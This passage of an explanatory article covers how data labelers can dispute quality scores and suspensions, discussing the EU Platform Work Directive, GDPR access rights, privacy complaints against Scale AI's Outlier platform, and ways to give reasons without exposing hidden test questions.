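Labelers might appeal every lost point if they had nothing to lose by doing so. A requester could limit each person to five open appeals a month and give one back whenever an appeal succeeds. The requester should also pay labelers for the time they spend on successful appeals, since they have done some of its quality control.

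### How often appeals succeed

No labeling company appears to publish its success rate for appeals. The closest figure comes from a Human Rights Watch survey of other platform workers in Texas, cited in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Nearly a third of the workers surveyed said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those deactivated later cleared their names.

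That is a worrying number of mistaken deactivations, but it isn't a success rate for appeals, because some of the others may never have appealed. Accusations of wrongdoing are also different from low accuracy scores, so the figure can't be used to predict how many labelers would win appeals.

Even a published success rate for appeals would need careful reading. Suppose the labeler with 140 recorded errors appeals 27 of the 45 that were recorded by mistake and 19 of the 95 real ones. If the second reviewer always decides correctly, 59% of the appeals succeed, although only 32% of the recorded errors were mistaken and only 5% of the answer key was wrong. The labeler doesn't appeal the other 18 mistaken marks, but the requester can look for them by checking a random sample of undisputed errors.

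Labelers also won't appeal when they and the key are both wrong, which would happen on about five of the 1,000 questions. Appeals mostly reveal the errors in the key that lower somebody's score, so the requester still needs its own checks.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

Some labelers in the European Union should soon have a legal right to parts of this process. The Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) sets minimum rules for companies that use automated systems to organize people's work. Its text mentions crowdwork platforms and gives "tagging" as an example of their tasks, though public discussion of the directive is mostly about delivery riders and drivers.

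Platforms have to tell workers what they monitor and evaluate, why, and who receives the data. When software makes or supports decisions, they must also explain the main factors, their weight, and the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment. Workers should get this information by their first working day, before relevant changes, and whenever they ask. These disclosures would address many of the complaints about unclear metrics that American data workers made to their union.

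A human must make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone. Platforms must also have enough trained staff to oversee their systems, with the authority to overrule them. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how those systems affect workers.

The directive gives workers the right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and to discuss it with a contact person. If a platform suspends a worker, refuses to pay for their work or makes a similarly serious decision, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise written reply. Limiting someone's access to assignments counts as restricting their account, so a platform may have to give written reasons to a labeler who stops getting work because of a low score.

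This is weaker than a full right of appeal. If a decision infringed the worker's rights, for example through discrimination, the platform must correct it or compensate the worker. But the text doesn't expressly require the platform to reverse a suspension just because a gold answer was wrong, or to pay the worker during the review.

Platforms may not use their automated systems to process personal data about workers' emotional or psychological state. Software that guessed from typing patterns whether a red-teamer was upset would therefore be illegal, even if the company wanted to help. An anonymous stress survey, kept separate from the scoring system, would probably be allowed.

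The same article prohibits using personal data to infer someone's political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. A platform could still measure whether a labeler wrongly flags posts that favor immigration, but it couldn't use those labels to infer the labeler's politics.

The directive also requires platforms to give workers a way to communicate privately with one another, and bars platforms from monitoring what they write there. Labelers need such a channel to compare their treatment and organize, but they could also use it to share answers to hidden gold questions. Since the platform may not read the messages, it would have to protect its tests by replacing them.

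### Which labelers the directive covers

The rules depend on where the labeler works, so a platform based in San Francisco has to follow them for work that people do in the EU.

| Labeler | Does the directive apply? |
|---|---|
| Freelancer in the EU, on a platform that scores or assigns work automatically | Probably |
| Labeler in the EU who works for the platform through a subcontractor | Probably, with the same level of protection |
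| Employee of a labeling company in the EU | Only if the company meets the definition of a platform |
| Researcher who labels data at their own lab | Probably not |
| Labeler in Kenya or the United States, even for a European lab | No |

Freelancers are covered by the rules on information, data and human review, but not by the health and safety rules, which forbid platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers. However, if the facts show that a platform directs and controls a freelancer's work, the law will presume the freelancer is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

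The rights to an explanation and review also exclude "business users", a term from another EU law for people and companies that sell to consumers through a platform. Labelers usually work for businesses rather than consumers, so this exclusion probably won't affect most of them.

In most countries, labelers can't yet rely on any of this. The directive works through national laws, which member states had to pass by 2 December 2026. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, and that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. Stawiska (2026) put the final count at four in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The fourth is probably Lithuania, which Haász tags alongside the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok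 és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026).

Until Germany passes its law, a labeler there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, but can use the EU's existing privacy law.

### Access and automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies directly in every EU member state. It lets people ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the company normally has a month to respond.

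A labeler's scores and reviewers' comments on their work are probably personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice decided that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data, but that the exam questions were not. By the same reasoning, a labeler could see their own answers to hidden gold questions without having a right to the questions. This protects the tests, but a list of answers such as "safe, safe, unsafe" is little help in disputing a score without the questions.

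The GDPR also restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Where a company is allowed to make such a decision, the person affected can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The rule's weakness is that it may not apply if a manager looks at a labeler's score and makes the decision themselves. The directive covers more cases because it includes decisions that software only supports.

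Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

Access requests could become harder to use. The Digital Omnibus, a proposed EU package of changes to digital laws, would amend the GDPR article on how companies handle requests. FES, a German political foundation, argues that this would probably hinder workers who use access requests to uncover other violations, such as unpaid hours. A labeler who wants evidence to dispute a suspension could face the same problem.

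### The complaints about Outlier

The right of access is of little use if a company doesn't answer requests, as is alleged of Scale AI. On 27 October 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints about the company's Outlier platform with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb alleges that Scale AI collects huge amounts of workers' personal data, tracks them invasively and forces them to go through biometric identity checks to earn money.

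The group also claims that four workers asked for their data and got no answer (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). If that is true, those workers couldn't check or correct what the company had recorded about them.

Scale AI told The Register that the allegations were unfounded and inaccurate, and that it tells workers about its practices and requires their consent (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). The company told Reuters that its checks prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and help it pay people accurately. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

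Outlier's screen-monitoring notice shows why workers might need reasons for a decision. On monitored projects, the company can capture a worker's screen about once a minute. Popular AI reports that automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture. Where the Platform Work Directive is in force, a person would have to decide on the suspension, and the company would have to give the worker written reasons for suspending them or withholding pay.

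### Giving reasons without giving away the tests

Requesters have to keep hidden gold secret, but labelers can't dispute a decision they don't understand. The directive calls for a "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated reply" without specifying whether platforms must show the test items. "Your work did not meet our quality standards" is surely too vague. A better notice might read:

"Between 1 and 14 May, you gave the expected answer on 28 of 40 test items (70%). The minimum is 80%. Nine of your 12 errors were veiled threats that you marked harmless. We have attached three of them, with the guideline passages that apply. If you disagree, a reviewer who has not seen your work before will check all 12."

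The three attached items have to leave the pool, but the other 37 stay secret. The labeler can dispute those three and can also argue, without seeing any gold questions, that the test was too short, because 28 right answers out of 40 are compatible with a true accuracy between about 55% and 82%.

Showing every missed item would use up the pool much faster. If 20 labelers appeal in a week and each sees six random items from a pool of 200, together they will see about 91 different items.

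A requester can avoid most of this conflict by using hidden gold only to decide whose work needs a closer look, and basing any suspension on a reviewed sample of that person's ordinary work. Because the sample contains no test items, the requester can show the labeler every item in it and every reason for the decision.

Under the directive, a judge hearing a case must be able to order a platform to disclose confidential evidence, with measures to protect it. The judge could therefore examine live gold questions without making them public.

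Suspected AI use is a harder case, because reviewers may have instructions to keep their reasons secret. If automatic records of a labeler's speed supported a suspension, the directive would probably require the platform to give reasons. If a reviewer only read the answers, the labeler might have no right to reasons, since the rule covers only decisions that automated systems make or support.

### Voluntary standards and US contractors

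Labelers outside the EU depend more on voluntary standards. Fairwork, a research project coordinated by the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, scores platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. To meet its management standard, platforms must give workers a way to reach a human being and a documented process for appealing low ratings, refused payments and deactivation. They must not penalize workers who appeal.

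The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition that includes AI companies, addresses its guidelines to the companies that commission the work. It advises them to pay at least a living wage, test tasks first, write clear instructions and communicate regularly with workers. Following this advice could prevent many disputes, but Fairwork's standard is more useful to someone who already has a bad score. Neither organization can force a company to reverse a decision.

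US contractors have no general federal right to see their scores or to get reasons for a suspension, so their rights depend largely on their contracts and on state law. California's privacy law lets residents, including contractors, request the personal data that many larger companies hold about them, but the right to see a score doesn't oblige the company to reconsider it.

Some workers are challenging their status as contractors. *Scale AI under fire in suit filed by former worker*, published in December 2024, describes a class action in California alleging that Scale AI should have treated workers as employees. Employees have stronger rights to a minimum wage and overtime pay, but most US employers can dismiss them without giving a reason. Winning such a case therefore wouldn't by itself give labelers a right to dispute their scores.
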